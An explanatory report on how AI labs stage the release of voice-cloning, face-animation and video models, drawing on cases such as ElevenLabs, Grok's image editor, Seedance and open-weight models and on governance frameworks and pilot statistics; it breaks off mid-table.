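Microsoft's researchers announced VALL-E 2 in June 2024. It represents speech as a sequence of codes and predicts the next ones, much as a text model predicts words, and it can imitate a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. The researchers reported that it matched human speech in naturalness and similarity to the speaker on two standard collections of recordings. They said it was purely a research project, with no plans for a product or public access, and warned that it could be misused to fool voice checks or impersonate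 people. They wrote that any real use with new speakers should include a way to confirm that the speaker approved and a detector for synthetic speech.

VASA-1, announced two months earlier, made the face in a single photograph appear to speak a given recording. It worked in real time on one desktop graphics card, so it could have put a false face on a video call. Microsoft's researchers showed it almost entirely with invented faces. They said they would not release a demonstration, product or further technical details until they were certain people would use the technology responsibly and in line with regulation.

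Microsoft had said it would not release VASA-1 until it was certain the technology would be used responsibly. No company could be certain of that, and in autumn 2025 Microsoft used VASA-1 to animate faces for Copilot in a trial for some adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Users chose from 40 stylised faces that Microsoft supplied and could not add a photograph. This removed most of the risk of impersonation, but people could still become attached to a talking face.

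Another group at Microsoft was much less cautious, even as the company withheld a different voice-cloning model as too risky. In August 2025, the group published the weights of VibeVoice, a speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation and copy voices from short samples. Microsoft took down the code within about two weeks, explaining that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended, but users had already made copies.

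### How Microsoft approves a custom voice

Microsoft has sold synthetic copies of real voices since before any of these research projects. Its Custom Neural Voice became generally available in February 2021, but only to approved customers. AT&T used it for a Bugs Bunny who talked to visitors in a Dallas shop, and Duolingo for the characters in its language lessons. An ordinary project goes through these steps:

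1. The customer submits a form identifying the company and describing what it wants the voice for. Microsoft accepts only certain uses and, in general, only customers who already work with its account managers.
2. Microsoft reviews the application. If it approves, the customer agrees to a code of conduct that forbids deception and requires the customer to tell listeners that the voice is synthetic.
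3. The customer gives the speaker Microsoft's explanation of how the technology works and obtains written permission.
4. The speaker records a set statement giving their name and the company's name and acknowledging that the company will make a synthetic version of their voice.
5. The customer uploads this statement along with the training recordings, typically at least 300 sentences for a professional voice.
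6. Microsoft's software compares the speaker in the statement with the speaker in the training recordings. If they don't match, it refuses to build the voice.
7. Once the voice is ready, the customer uses it through Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can withdraw access if the customer breaks the rules.

OpenAI later adopted a similar approval process for voices made from recordings. Neither company's software can determine whether an actor understood the contract or felt free to refuse. A customer of either company could try to fake the consent statement, but a company known to Microsoft's account managers would risk its contract and reputation. Human review therefore provides much of the protection that the recording check can't.

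The application is a permanent part of the product. Microsoft does not promise to drop it after learning from the first customers, and kept it even as the technology came to need far less audio. In May 2024 Microsoft made "personal voice" generally available, again only to approved customers. It can copy a speaker's voice from a recording as short as five seconds, after the speaker has recorded a consent statement. Customers can build apps in which each user creates a voice, which OpenAI forbade Voice Engine's testers from doing.

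So Microsoft was already selling voice cloning from a few seconds of audio when its researchers declined to release VALL-E 2 the next month. The company withheld that research model and did not offer open access to voice cloning in general.

Microsoft's permanent restriction on access can exclude people with good reasons to want a synthetic voice. A person who is losing their speech may have neither an account manager nor a business that Microsoft would accept as a customer, so they have to rely on a hospital or software company having applied.

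### What do the different gates control?

A company that publishes a method but withholds the model keeps it from ordinary users but helps skilled ones copy it. After Microsoft published the first VALL-E paper in January 2023, independent programmers wrote their own versions, and by August one of them had released trained weights for a multilingual version. They didn't have to invent the method, but they still needed data and computing power. Withholding a model therefore delays others for a period that depends on how hard the model is to copy. Publication also lets other researchers check the results and build detectors, but they can't measure the system's safeguards without access to it.

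An application process controls who uses the model and for what. It suits voice cloning because the company can require customers to provide evidence that the speaker agreed, which is the most important question. It suits casual creative tools much less well, since few people would fill in a form and wait for a review to animate a pet photo.

A high price limits access to people willing to pay it, but willingness to pay is a poor guide to intentions. In May 2026 Digital Applied (2026) listed AI Ultra at $100 or $200 a month, depending on the version, compared with $19.99 for Pro and $7.99 for Plus. The magician who made the fake Biden recording for the New Hampshire robocall received $150. An Ultra subscription would not be too expensive for a political consultant or a gang that steals thousands of dollars from each victim.

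Charging for access still has some safety benefits. It reduces the number of users, so the developer has less activity to monitor and can discover problems before they affect millions of people. It discourages pranksters and many teenagers. It also makes bans more effective, because someone who loses an account has to pay again. Unless the card is stolen, the payment may also help investigators trace them. But a modest fee provides much of this benefit, so it would be hard to justify charging $200 instead of $20 for safety reasons.

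Computing cost explains more of the difference. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google charges developers $17.50 for a million tokens of Genie 4's video and sound, and each second uses 5,760 tokens. That comes to about $6.05 a minute, or $12.10 for a two-minute session, the longest allowed. A $100 subscription would pay for about 16 and a half minutes and a $200 one for about 33. The price may include a large profit, so it doesn't show what Genie 4 costs to run, but Google clearly could not offer unlimited sessions on a $20 plan at anything near that price.

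Google's other limits on developers also suggest a shortage of computing power. 凤凰网 reports that there is no free tier, and that the lowest paid tier allows two simultaneous sessions and 50 requests a day, while the highest allows ten sessions and 1,000 requests. Google serves the model only from US data centres, and control becomes jerky when the network delay exceeds 150 milliseconds, so people far away may get poor service even where no rule excludes them.

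Gemini Omni is a clearer test because Google has charged different prices for the same model. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that when Google released the model in November 2026, only Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, but free users could try some of the new features in Google's video tools Flow and Vids. Google would not have given free users this access if it had considered the model too dangerous for people who didn't pay $100 a month. The restriction on the Gemini app looks like a way to sell subscriptions or ration servers.

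Where Google was worried about impersonation, it restricted what all subscribers could do, whatever they paid. When Omni launched, speech editing wasn't available to any subscriber. Vids offers avatars to Pro, Ultra and business customers, but only in the account holder's own likeness.

### Did withholding last?

The companies rarely released the exact model they had withheld, but most offered a related capability within a year and a half. The table shows the first substantial expansion of access beyond researchers and selected testers, though in several cases access was still limited.

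| Withheld model | Announced | First wider offering | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen Video | October 2022 | Veo 2, for paying subscribers, April 2025 | 30 months |
| MusicLM | January 2023 | Public test with a waitlist, May 2023 | Under 4 months |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Audiobox demonstration, November 2023 | 5 months |
| VASA-1 | April 2024 | Copilot trial with preset faces, autumn 2025 | 17 months |
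| Movie Gen | October 2024 | Video edits with preset instructions, June 2025 | 8 months |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Project Genie, for American Ultra subscribers, January 2026 | 6 months |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Ultra subscribers and paying developers, November 2026 | 3 weeks |

Competition probably shortened some of these waits. Google opened Veo's waitlist three months after OpenAI previewed Sora, and Meta launched Vibes five days before Sora 2. But the dates alone can't show that one release caused another, because the models were also becoming cheaper and better, and companies prepare products for months.

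Voice cloning is an exception, because rival products did not end Meta's or Microsoft's restraint. ElevenLabs was selling it by early 2023, before Meta withheld Voicebox and well before Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, and people could soon download free alternatives. Meta still began with a demonstration that required a live reading, and Microsoft kept its application form. Both had large existing businesses to protect and could earn little from anonymous customers who wanted to copy other people's voices.

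Meta's and Microsoft's restraint limited what people could do with their products, but a determined impersonator could still use ElevenLabs or download a model. The restraint may have prevented some harm anyway, because Meta's apps have billions of users, many of whom would try a voice-cloning button if they saw one but would never look for a specialist tool.

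## What happened when developers released widely or published the weights?

ElevenLabs opened voice cloning to everyone in late January 2023, before it could check whose voice a customer was copying. Anyone could create a free account, upload about a minute of someone's speech and have the clone read any text. Within a week, users of the message board 4chan were sharing fake recordings of celebrities making racist and violent remarks. In one, an imitation of the actress Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*.

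On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and listed possible responses: asking customers for payment details or identity documents, having them read a set text to prove that a voice was theirs, or withdrawing the tool and approving each request by hand. It chose payment and within days limited cloning to paid plans, which started at $5 a month. The company said that almost all the malicious clips had come from free, anonymous accounts. It could already trace a clip to the account used to make it, but this was of little use when it didn't know who owned the account.

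Requiring payment made customers easier to identify, but it didn't show whether the person whose voice was being cloned had agreed. A year after the change, a magician used ElevenLabs to imitate President Biden for the New Hampshire robocall. The company reportedly suspended the account, and in early 2024 it began blocking clones of some leading politicians' voices.

By 2025 ElevenLabs was checking some clones much more strictly than others. A "professional" clone required at least half an hour of recordings. Customers could make one only of their own voice, and had to read a text aloud so the software could compare it with the recordings. For an "instant" clone, made from a minute or two of speech, they only had to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six companies' cloning products that year and criticised ElevenLabs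 and three others for having no technical check of consent.

The stricter check therefore applied to the clones that are hardest for an impostor to make, since few people have half an hour of a stranger's clean speech. A short sample is often enough to deceive listeners. Barrington and colleagues made ElevenLabs clones from only two recordings of each speaker, and listeners usually mistook the clones for the real person.

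A pilot with a few chosen firms would probably not have attracted 4chan's pranksters. But ElevenLabs could have predicted without a pilot that people would imitate celebrities, and it could have introduced every measure on its January list before the launch.

### Grok's image editor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, allowed more sexual content than most of its rivals. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A journalist at The Verge soon received topless videos of Taylor Swift without having asked for nudity. RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, warned that the setting would lead to abuse.

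In late December xAI added image editing to Grok on X, Musk's social network. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which Virginia says all users had the generation and editing features that month. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, sexualise it and circulate it on the same network.

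People began making sexualised images with Grok almost immediately. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that found Grok produced 7,751 of them in one hour on 8 January 2026. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gives an estimated total of about 3 million in less than two weeks, including thousands that appeared to show minors. The estimate doesn't show how many of the adults had consented. Even if it is several times too high, the abuse was too common to blame on a few unusually skilled users.

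X first limited the editor to paying subscribers. It then announced further measures under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. These included blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk's companies took weeks to get the situation under control, and that Musk praised X's user growth in the meantime. As with ElevenLabs, the first restriction reduced the number of anonymous users but did not require the consent of the person pictured.

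Regulators responded within weeks:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January.
- Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation the same month. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October it published an update, Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).
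- The European Union opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says it will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the EU.

The Commission said that these risks "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission's investigation therefore covers both the images and the preparation that staged release is meant to allow.

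Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, accusing them of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The defendants include SpaceX, which bought xAI in February. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company had already sued one such user in July. The courts have not yet decided the states' claims.

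xAI's defence would be stronger if nobody had seen the problem coming. Grok Imagine had been public for more than four months when the editor arrived, and both the journalist's test and RAINN's warning concerned sexual images of people who had not consented. In effect xAI had already had a trial period, but it went on to release a tool that made this abuse easier.

### xAI's custom voices

xAI limits voice cloning by place and by customer type, but the second limit is weaker than it sounds. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, last updated on 15 October 2026, the feature is available only in the United States and not in Illinois. A customer uploads a recording of up to two minutes and can use the clone at once, for reading text aloud or for live conversation.

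Only customers with an enterprise contract can create voice clones through xAI's API. Other customers can create up to 30 for free in its web console. The contract requirement makes it harder for a small customer to build an app that clones thousands of voices automatically, but a fraudster needs only one clone and can make it in the console.

OpenAI requires every customer who wants to clone a recorded voice to go through its sales team and provide a recorded statement of consent. xAI's guide covers choosing a microphone and reducing echo but doesn't mention a consent statement, though the console may still ask for one. The exclusion of Illinois more likely reflects the state's law on voiceprints than a particular concern about fraud by its residents.

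### ByteDance and Seedance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, introduced its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. Pan Tianhong, a well-known technology reviewer, showed that the model could produce speech that sounded like him from a photograph of his face. ByteDance quickly stopped users from using pictures of real people as references. Users who wanted to appear in a video had to record their face and voice first.

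That month, a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread around the world. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted work on a massive scale. Disney and Paramount sent legal demands, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of performers' likenesses. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. In March, The Information reported that the company had paused the model's global launch because of the copyright disputes. Later that month, ByteDance began offering Seedance 2.0 through its editing app CapCut in several countries, but did not allow uploads containing real faces.

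Releasing the model in China first gave ByteDance a chance to change it before most people elsewhere could use it. But this did not protect foreign actors and studios, because the videos spread to countries where the model wasn't available. OpenAI had the same problem a few months earlier, when it limited access to Sora by invitation.

ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, as a closed model on 31 July, according to 虎嗅's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), a Chinese comparison of two video models. It could make 30 seconds of video at a time. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5* (2026) reports that in October ByteDance gave 20 studios and directors around the world a version that raised the maximum resolution from 1080p to 4K. About 20 works were in trials, and a satellite television channel might show one as early as November.

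This trusted-partner release looks more like product testing and marketing than an attempt to limit misuse. Film-makers are good judges of fine detail on a large screen, but a fake video can deceive someone watching on a phone at 1080p or lower.

ByteDance's restrictions have also lowered its score in a model ranking. In October the Chinese evaluation project SuperCLUE ranked models that animate a still picture, and gave zero for any task a model could not complete, even when the cause was a limit on real people, clip length or content. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports that these zeros lowered the scores of Seedance 2.5, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6. MiniMax H3, whose developer had published its weights, came first with 71.46 points, against 64.63 for Seedance 2.5. H3 may be the better model anyway, but a customer who saw only the ranking could mistake a safeguard for a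 lack of ability.

### How far can these launches be compared?

Abuse or complaints appeared within days of the ElevenLabs, Grok and Seedance releases, and the companies then added restrictions they could have planned in advance. But the companies differ in much more than how widely they released their products. xAI promoted a sexual setting and put its editor inside a huge social network. ElevenLabs was a new company with one product and little moderation experience. ByteDance's best-known dispute was about film stars and copyright, and studios have the lawyers and publicity to make a complaint heard quickly.

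Celebrity pranks and images on X are also easy to find because people post them publicly, while a telephone fraud in the same week might have gone unnoticed. These launches are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often wide releases cause trouble. OpenAI announced GPT-Live and opened it to ChatGPT users worldwide on the same day, but let them use only preset voices. How many people a developer admits may therefore matter less than what it lets them do.

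### Why publication cannot be reversed

X could limit Grok's editor in January because every request went through its owner's servers. A developer that publishes weights cannot limit downloaded copies this way, because they keep working, even offline, after the developer deletes the original.

Copies of MiniMax H3 spread quickly. MiniMax, a Chinese company, launched the model on 31 July 2026 and published its weights in August. Just over three weeks later, it had more than 24 million downloads and over 300 public derivatives, according to *英伟达团队下场！国产视频模型开源，硅谷公司上门谈授权* (江, 2026). There were probably far fewer users than downloads, because one person or automated system can download the same files many times. Even so, MiniMax could not realistically have found and removed every copy.

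Outsiders also adapted H3 to run on ordinary computers. One group reduced the memory the model needed so that it ran on more consumer graphics cards, and the programmer antirez wrote software to run it on Apple computers. Improvements like these can make a model more dangerous or more useful than it was when the developer tested it.

Coqui published the weights of a speech model that copied a voice from about six seconds of audio. People could still use the model after the company closed in early 2024. In 2025, ByteDance published most of its MegaTTS 3 speech model but withheld the part that processes a new speaker's recording. It offered to process samples itself after checking them. An outside developer later trained and published a substitute for the withheld part.

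Someone leaked the Stable Diffusion weights in August 2022, 12 days after hosted access began, while Stability AI was sharing them with researchers. The leak mattered less than it might have because Stability AI published the weights itself later that month. But a company that wanted to use a long hosted period to decide whether to publish would have lost that choice. Each researcher or partner who receives the files is another person who could leak them, unlike partners who use a model through an API.

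Websites that distribute models can still make them harder to find, but users can upload copies elsewhere. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai, a site for sharing customised image and video models, banned models designed to reproduce real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for almost five months.

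### Which open video models do people use for sexual content?

Kamachee and colleagues wanted to know whether a few open-weight models accounted for most sexual deepfake videos. They could not ethically or legally search for the abusive material, so they measured sexual content in general and assumed that models popular for one would be popular for the other.

The researchers selected general-purpose video models that developers had put on Hugging Face since the start of 2024 and that had more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025, which gave them ten model families. They then counted search results for each family in three general and three sexual forums on Reddit, on Civitai and on an archive of Civitai's models. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. A ratio above 1 means that people used or discussed the model disproportionately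 for sexual content.

The table lists six of the ten families and the safeguards their developers reported. Alibaba developed Wan, Stability AI developed Stable Video Diffusion, and Nvidia developed Cosmos.

| Model | Reddit posts | Customised models | Videos on Civitai | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on filtering training data |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | not available | Licence terms only |
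| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | One line in the licence |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | not available | Testing for sexual content, and a sentence in the licence |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | not available | None |

The researchers say the first four are disproportionately used for sexual content. The evidence is strongest for Wan, which scored above 1 on every measure and accounted for 94% of the sexual videos they counted on Civitai. But it also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos there, so its large share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its general popularity. LTX-Video scored above 1 on only one measure and was rarely mentioned in the sexual forums on Reddit.

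None of the ten developers mentioned a staged release or tests of what their model could do after being retrained to produce sexual content. The researchers wrote to all ten, and only the developers of CogVideoX replied. They said they had filtered some training data and tested for sexual content, but gave no details. The search covered documents in English, so Chinese developers in particular may have reported more elsewhere.

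Reported safeguards also don't predict the ratios well. Stability AI's licence explicitly banned non-consensual sexual imagery, but Stable Video Diffusion was still popular in the sexual forums, since a licence has little effect on users the developer can't monitor. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, yet people used that model mostly for other things. The researchers acknowledge that they could not directly test whether better safeguards led to less abuse, because companies disclose so little.

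Their measure also gave little indication of how much a hosted product would later be abused. In November 2025 they applied it to Grok Imagine and found a ratio of 0.58 on Reddit, well below Wan's. A month later xAI added the editor to X, and abuse became far more widespread.

Stable Diffusion's history offers better evidence about filtering sexual images out of training data. Stability AI trained the first version on largely unfiltered internet images and included a filter that users could switch off. The company removed adult images from the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Searches on Civitai later returned more than 179,000 results for sexual content made with version 1, but only 128 for version 2. Stability AI gave no details about filtering for its next major model, SDXL, and searches for sexual content made with that model returned at least 300,000 results.

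These totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The researchers found 186 sexual customised models based on it, or 0.20 for every non-sexual one, which implies only about 930 non-sexual models, against roughly 76,000 for version 1. The ratio for version 1 was 0.49, so the sexual share fell, but by much less than the totals suggest. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it could not make sexual images. A developer that filters its data may therefore reduce abuse partly by losing users to a less careful rival.

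OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, contrasts with the first Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit prompts and kept the model on its own servers. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals, while versions of Stable Diffusion soon became common tools for this. OpenAI restricted both the training data and access to the model, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

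The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, discovered 3,440 realistic AI videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These totals cover only the videos the charity found and don't show which models made them.

### The case for open weights

Developers can't recall published weights, which makes abuse hard to stop but also protects legitimate users. OpenAI took face descriptions away from blind testers in the middle of a pilot, and closed Sora about five months after it stopped requiring invitations. Nobody can withdraw H3 from someone who has a working copy. A film-maker with a copy of a model can finish a project on the same version, even if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its rules.

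Running a model locally can also protect privacy. A hospital could recreate a patient's voice without sending recordings to another company, and a journalist could process footage of a confidential source on a computer with no internet connection. A person losing their speech could recreate their own voice without having an account manager at Microsoft or reading OpenAI's consent sentence word for word.

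Researchers need a model's weights for some kinds of safety work. They can probe a hosted model's answers, but can't examine how it produces them or test changes to its internal workings. For example, researchers have developed ways to make image models "unlearn" sexual content, which outsiders could not have done for a model they could reach only through an API. Many of these methods are easy to undo, but Kamachee and colleagues describe one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining.

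Open weights also make other companies less dependent on a few developers. 江 describes how an Nvidia team used H3 to build a tool for higher-resolution video, and how the American start-up Pika made a version that works in fewer steps. Neither had to train a video model from scratch. Some of these projects involved licences from MiniMax, so the company could still earn money from the weights after publishing them.

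Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this case and do not argue for banning open models. They want developers to filter training data, try to remove harmful abilities, test modified versions and offer hosted access before publishing. Architects, teachers and most film-makers would lose little if a model had never learned from pornography, but adults who make sexual art with consent would lose more.

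Voice cloning is harder to make safe by filtering the training data. Patients and impostors need the same ability, so filtering can't remove one use and keep the other. A developer can publish a model with only preset voices, but this gives up the main benefit for patients, and the history of MegaTTS 3 suggests that someone may restore cloning anyway.

### Has Sand.ai published MAGI-2?

Sand.ai, a Chinese start-up, announced the video model MAGI-2 on 24 November 2026. It is offering hosted access before publishing the weights, although it has not presented this as a safety measure. The model has 480 billion parameters and makes up to 30 seconds of video with sound. Users can supply pictures, video and audio as references, and can edit existing footage.

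The next day Sand.ai opened API applications, giving priority to strategic partners, according to 杨 (2026), in *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布*. Individual creators could use the model through another service, LibTV. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (2026), an early test, reports that the company planned to publish the weights as soon as possible. It puts the price at 0.5 yuan a second, about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's at the same resolution.

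Sand.ai had apparently not published the full model's weights by 2 December, when its *MAGI-2* (2026) still promised open-source releases "soon". It had published weights for *MAGI-2 Preview*, a smaller, 114-billion-parameter model from August. The preview makes ten-second clips from text, with or without a still image, and lacks the full model's audio references and video editing. Until Sand.ai publishes the full model's weights, it can still study how people use those features and remove or restrict any that prove too easy to abuse.

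## How does a lab choose its first users and decide when to widen access?

Sand.ai gave priority to strategic partners when it opened applications for MAGI-2. Developers often describe their first users in such general terms, and they seldom explain what would lead them to admit everyone else. OpenAI has published some of its procedures. Those procedures and its past releases show roughly how a lab makes these decisions.

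### From a list of risks to a wider release

The lab begins by listing what could go wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the most serious risks in advance. The company generally describes lesser risks in a system card around the time of release, so outsiders learn of these only after OpenAI has made most of its decisions.

A lab may name its first users, but it rarely says why it chose them. Voice Engine's named partners worked in education, health care, disability and business video, which suggests that OpenAI wanted examples of clear benefit. It may also have preferred firms it already knew, or firms whose work would look good in an announcement.

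OpenAI publicly summarised the terms of use for Voice Engine, but labs generally keep the contracts private, so outsiders don't know what happens to a partner that breaks its contract.

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff identify safeguards for each way a model could cause severe harm, decide how to measure whether each safeguard works and set a threshold for its effectiveness. They then write a report on the results, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence.

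One safeguard that OpenAI recognises against a particular harm is "trust-based access", which means giving a model only to people who won't use it to cause that harm. The choice of first users is therefore a safeguard, and a lab gives it up when it opens the model to everyone. Before doing so, the lab needs protections that don't depend on trusting the user, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or catching misuse early enough to limit the damage. Any decision to widen access probably depends mainly on whether those protections are good enough, although OpenAI doesn't put it this way.

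While access is limited, the lab watches how people use the model. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-Live with the same systems it uses for its text models and can measure how common abuse is. The system card doesn't include any of those measurements.

Finally, the lab widens access, keeps it the same or withdraws it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on severe risks. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. A significant change in how OpenAI offers a model, such as publishing its weights, can require a new review. Admitting many more users might also count, though OpenAI doesn't list it as an example.

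OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, conclude that doing so doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Outsiders have to infer from events how much commercial pressure affects access decisions. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free up computing power, so the demand for computing power can help decide whether a product continues, and it presumably also affects how fast a lab admits new users.

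### Has any lab published a number?

A lab could announce that it will expand access from 1,000 users to 100,000 once its filter misses fewer than one in a set number of attempted imitations. OpenAI published no such condition for GPT-4o's voice or GPT-Live, and Google published none for speech editing in Gemini Omni. Another developer may have published one for a less prominent product, and labs may use such conditions internally.

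OpenAI's system cards report many test results, such as GPT-4o's 84% on questions about a speaker's characteristics, but don't give pass marks for them. The GPT-Live card sets one condition for adding a feature. OpenAI will reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the voice models more tools, but the card doesn't say what the reassessment must find.

A lab has some good reasons not to commit to widening access at a particular test score. The test may turn out to be too easy, and staff under pressure to launch may improve the score without making the product safer. A lab that has promised to expand at 99% might also find it awkward to hold back when testers discover a problem that the test didn't cover. It could avoid this by treating the score as a minimum and keeping the right to wait longer. If a lab publishes no minimum, outsiders can't tell whether it lowered its standard because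 a competitor was about to launch.

### Which guidance covers impersonation?

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed GPT-Live before its release. It concluded that neither voice model, working without the text model behind it, could plausibly reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the three categories that the Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI mentions impersonation, the risk most specific to voices, only in its account of the red teaming, so the company's most formal safety review did not cover that risk.

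This follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The FBI's total for all AI-related crime in 2025, $893 million, is less than 0.5% of $200 billion. OpenAI also requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Voice cloning might meet some of these tests, but its harm is clearly too small to count as severe under this definition.

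OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit this definition either, and said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it has other safety work for lesser harms. But those other processes have no published equivalent of the Safety Advisory Group's three options.

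The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes somewhat closer to covering impersonation. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market. The code's examples of safeguards include staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and admits more people as it learns from monitoring. The code doesn't specify how many people to admit or how long to wait.

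OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes election interference, so it would cover a fake recording of a president telling people not to vote, but it doesn't obviously cover a scammer impersonating someone's grandson to ask for money.

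OpenAI's threshold in this document is much lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. It includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Voice fraud usually causes losses through many separate calls, so even a very large combined total might never reach the threshold. OpenAI also says that it is still at an early stage of assessing manipulation, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A lab that takes this view has little reason to keep a voice model in a pilot because of manipulation, since it expects to learn about that risk mainly from real use.

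The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, media organisations and civil society groups, covers staged release and impersonation in separate documents. Its 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many purposes, recommends that labs start with staged releases and restricted access for the most advanced models. Its framework for synthetic media, from the same year, asks developers to consider the consent of the people shown and to disclose that media is synthetic. It also lists impersonating someone to obtain information or privileges as a harmful use. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a threshold for moving from one release stage to the next.

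Technical standards could eventually provide a criterion for widening access. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a catalogue of safety measures, including some for releasing models, that standards bodies can copy. They deliberately describe each measure without saying when a developer should use it. They consider the hardest step to be deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because this takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that a company's safety team or managers shouldn't make the moral judgement alone, but should find out what society will accept. In older industries, an approved standard may already define acceptable risk, but no comparable standard exists for the most advanced AI.

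Another reason labs don't publish numbers may be that an engineer can measure how often a filter misses a cloned voice, but can't work out from that rate how many victims would be too many.

Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. Regulators would place each system in one of three tiers of access, based on its capability, its autonomy, its area of use, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A voice-cloning tool would rank low on autonomy and general capability, but it might still face tighter controls because the proposal treats mass communication as a high-consequence area. Developers could assign tiers quickly but without independent checks, while lawmakers could set thresholds with more authority but slowly and crudely. Toh and Jain prefer a third option, an independent body such as a national AI safety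 institute, which would examine the developer's evidence.

### How much can a pilot of 10,000 conversations reveal?

Suppose that a voice model fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000 (a made-up rate), perhaps by encouraging a distressed user to hurt themselves. The lab runs a pilot of 10,000 conversations.

If p is the probability that a conversation fails, the probability that it goes well is 1−p. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all n of them go well is (1−p)^n. The chance that the lab sees at least one failure is therefore:

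1−(1−p)^n

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 10,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of revealing it. At the same rate, 150 million conversations after a general release would produce about 1,500 failures. More than 150 million people used ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week in July 2026, so a release on that scale would reach this total within a week if each person had one conversation.

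The lab doesn't know p, the failure rate per conversation. If it has seen no failures, it can use the "rule of three" to estimate how high p might still be. After n conversations without a failure, the lab can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1−p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which a pilot of n conversations would have only a 5% chance of no failures. When n is large, the solution is very close to 3/n.

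| Conversations in the pilot | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Highest likely rate after no failures | Failures at that rate in 150 million conversations |
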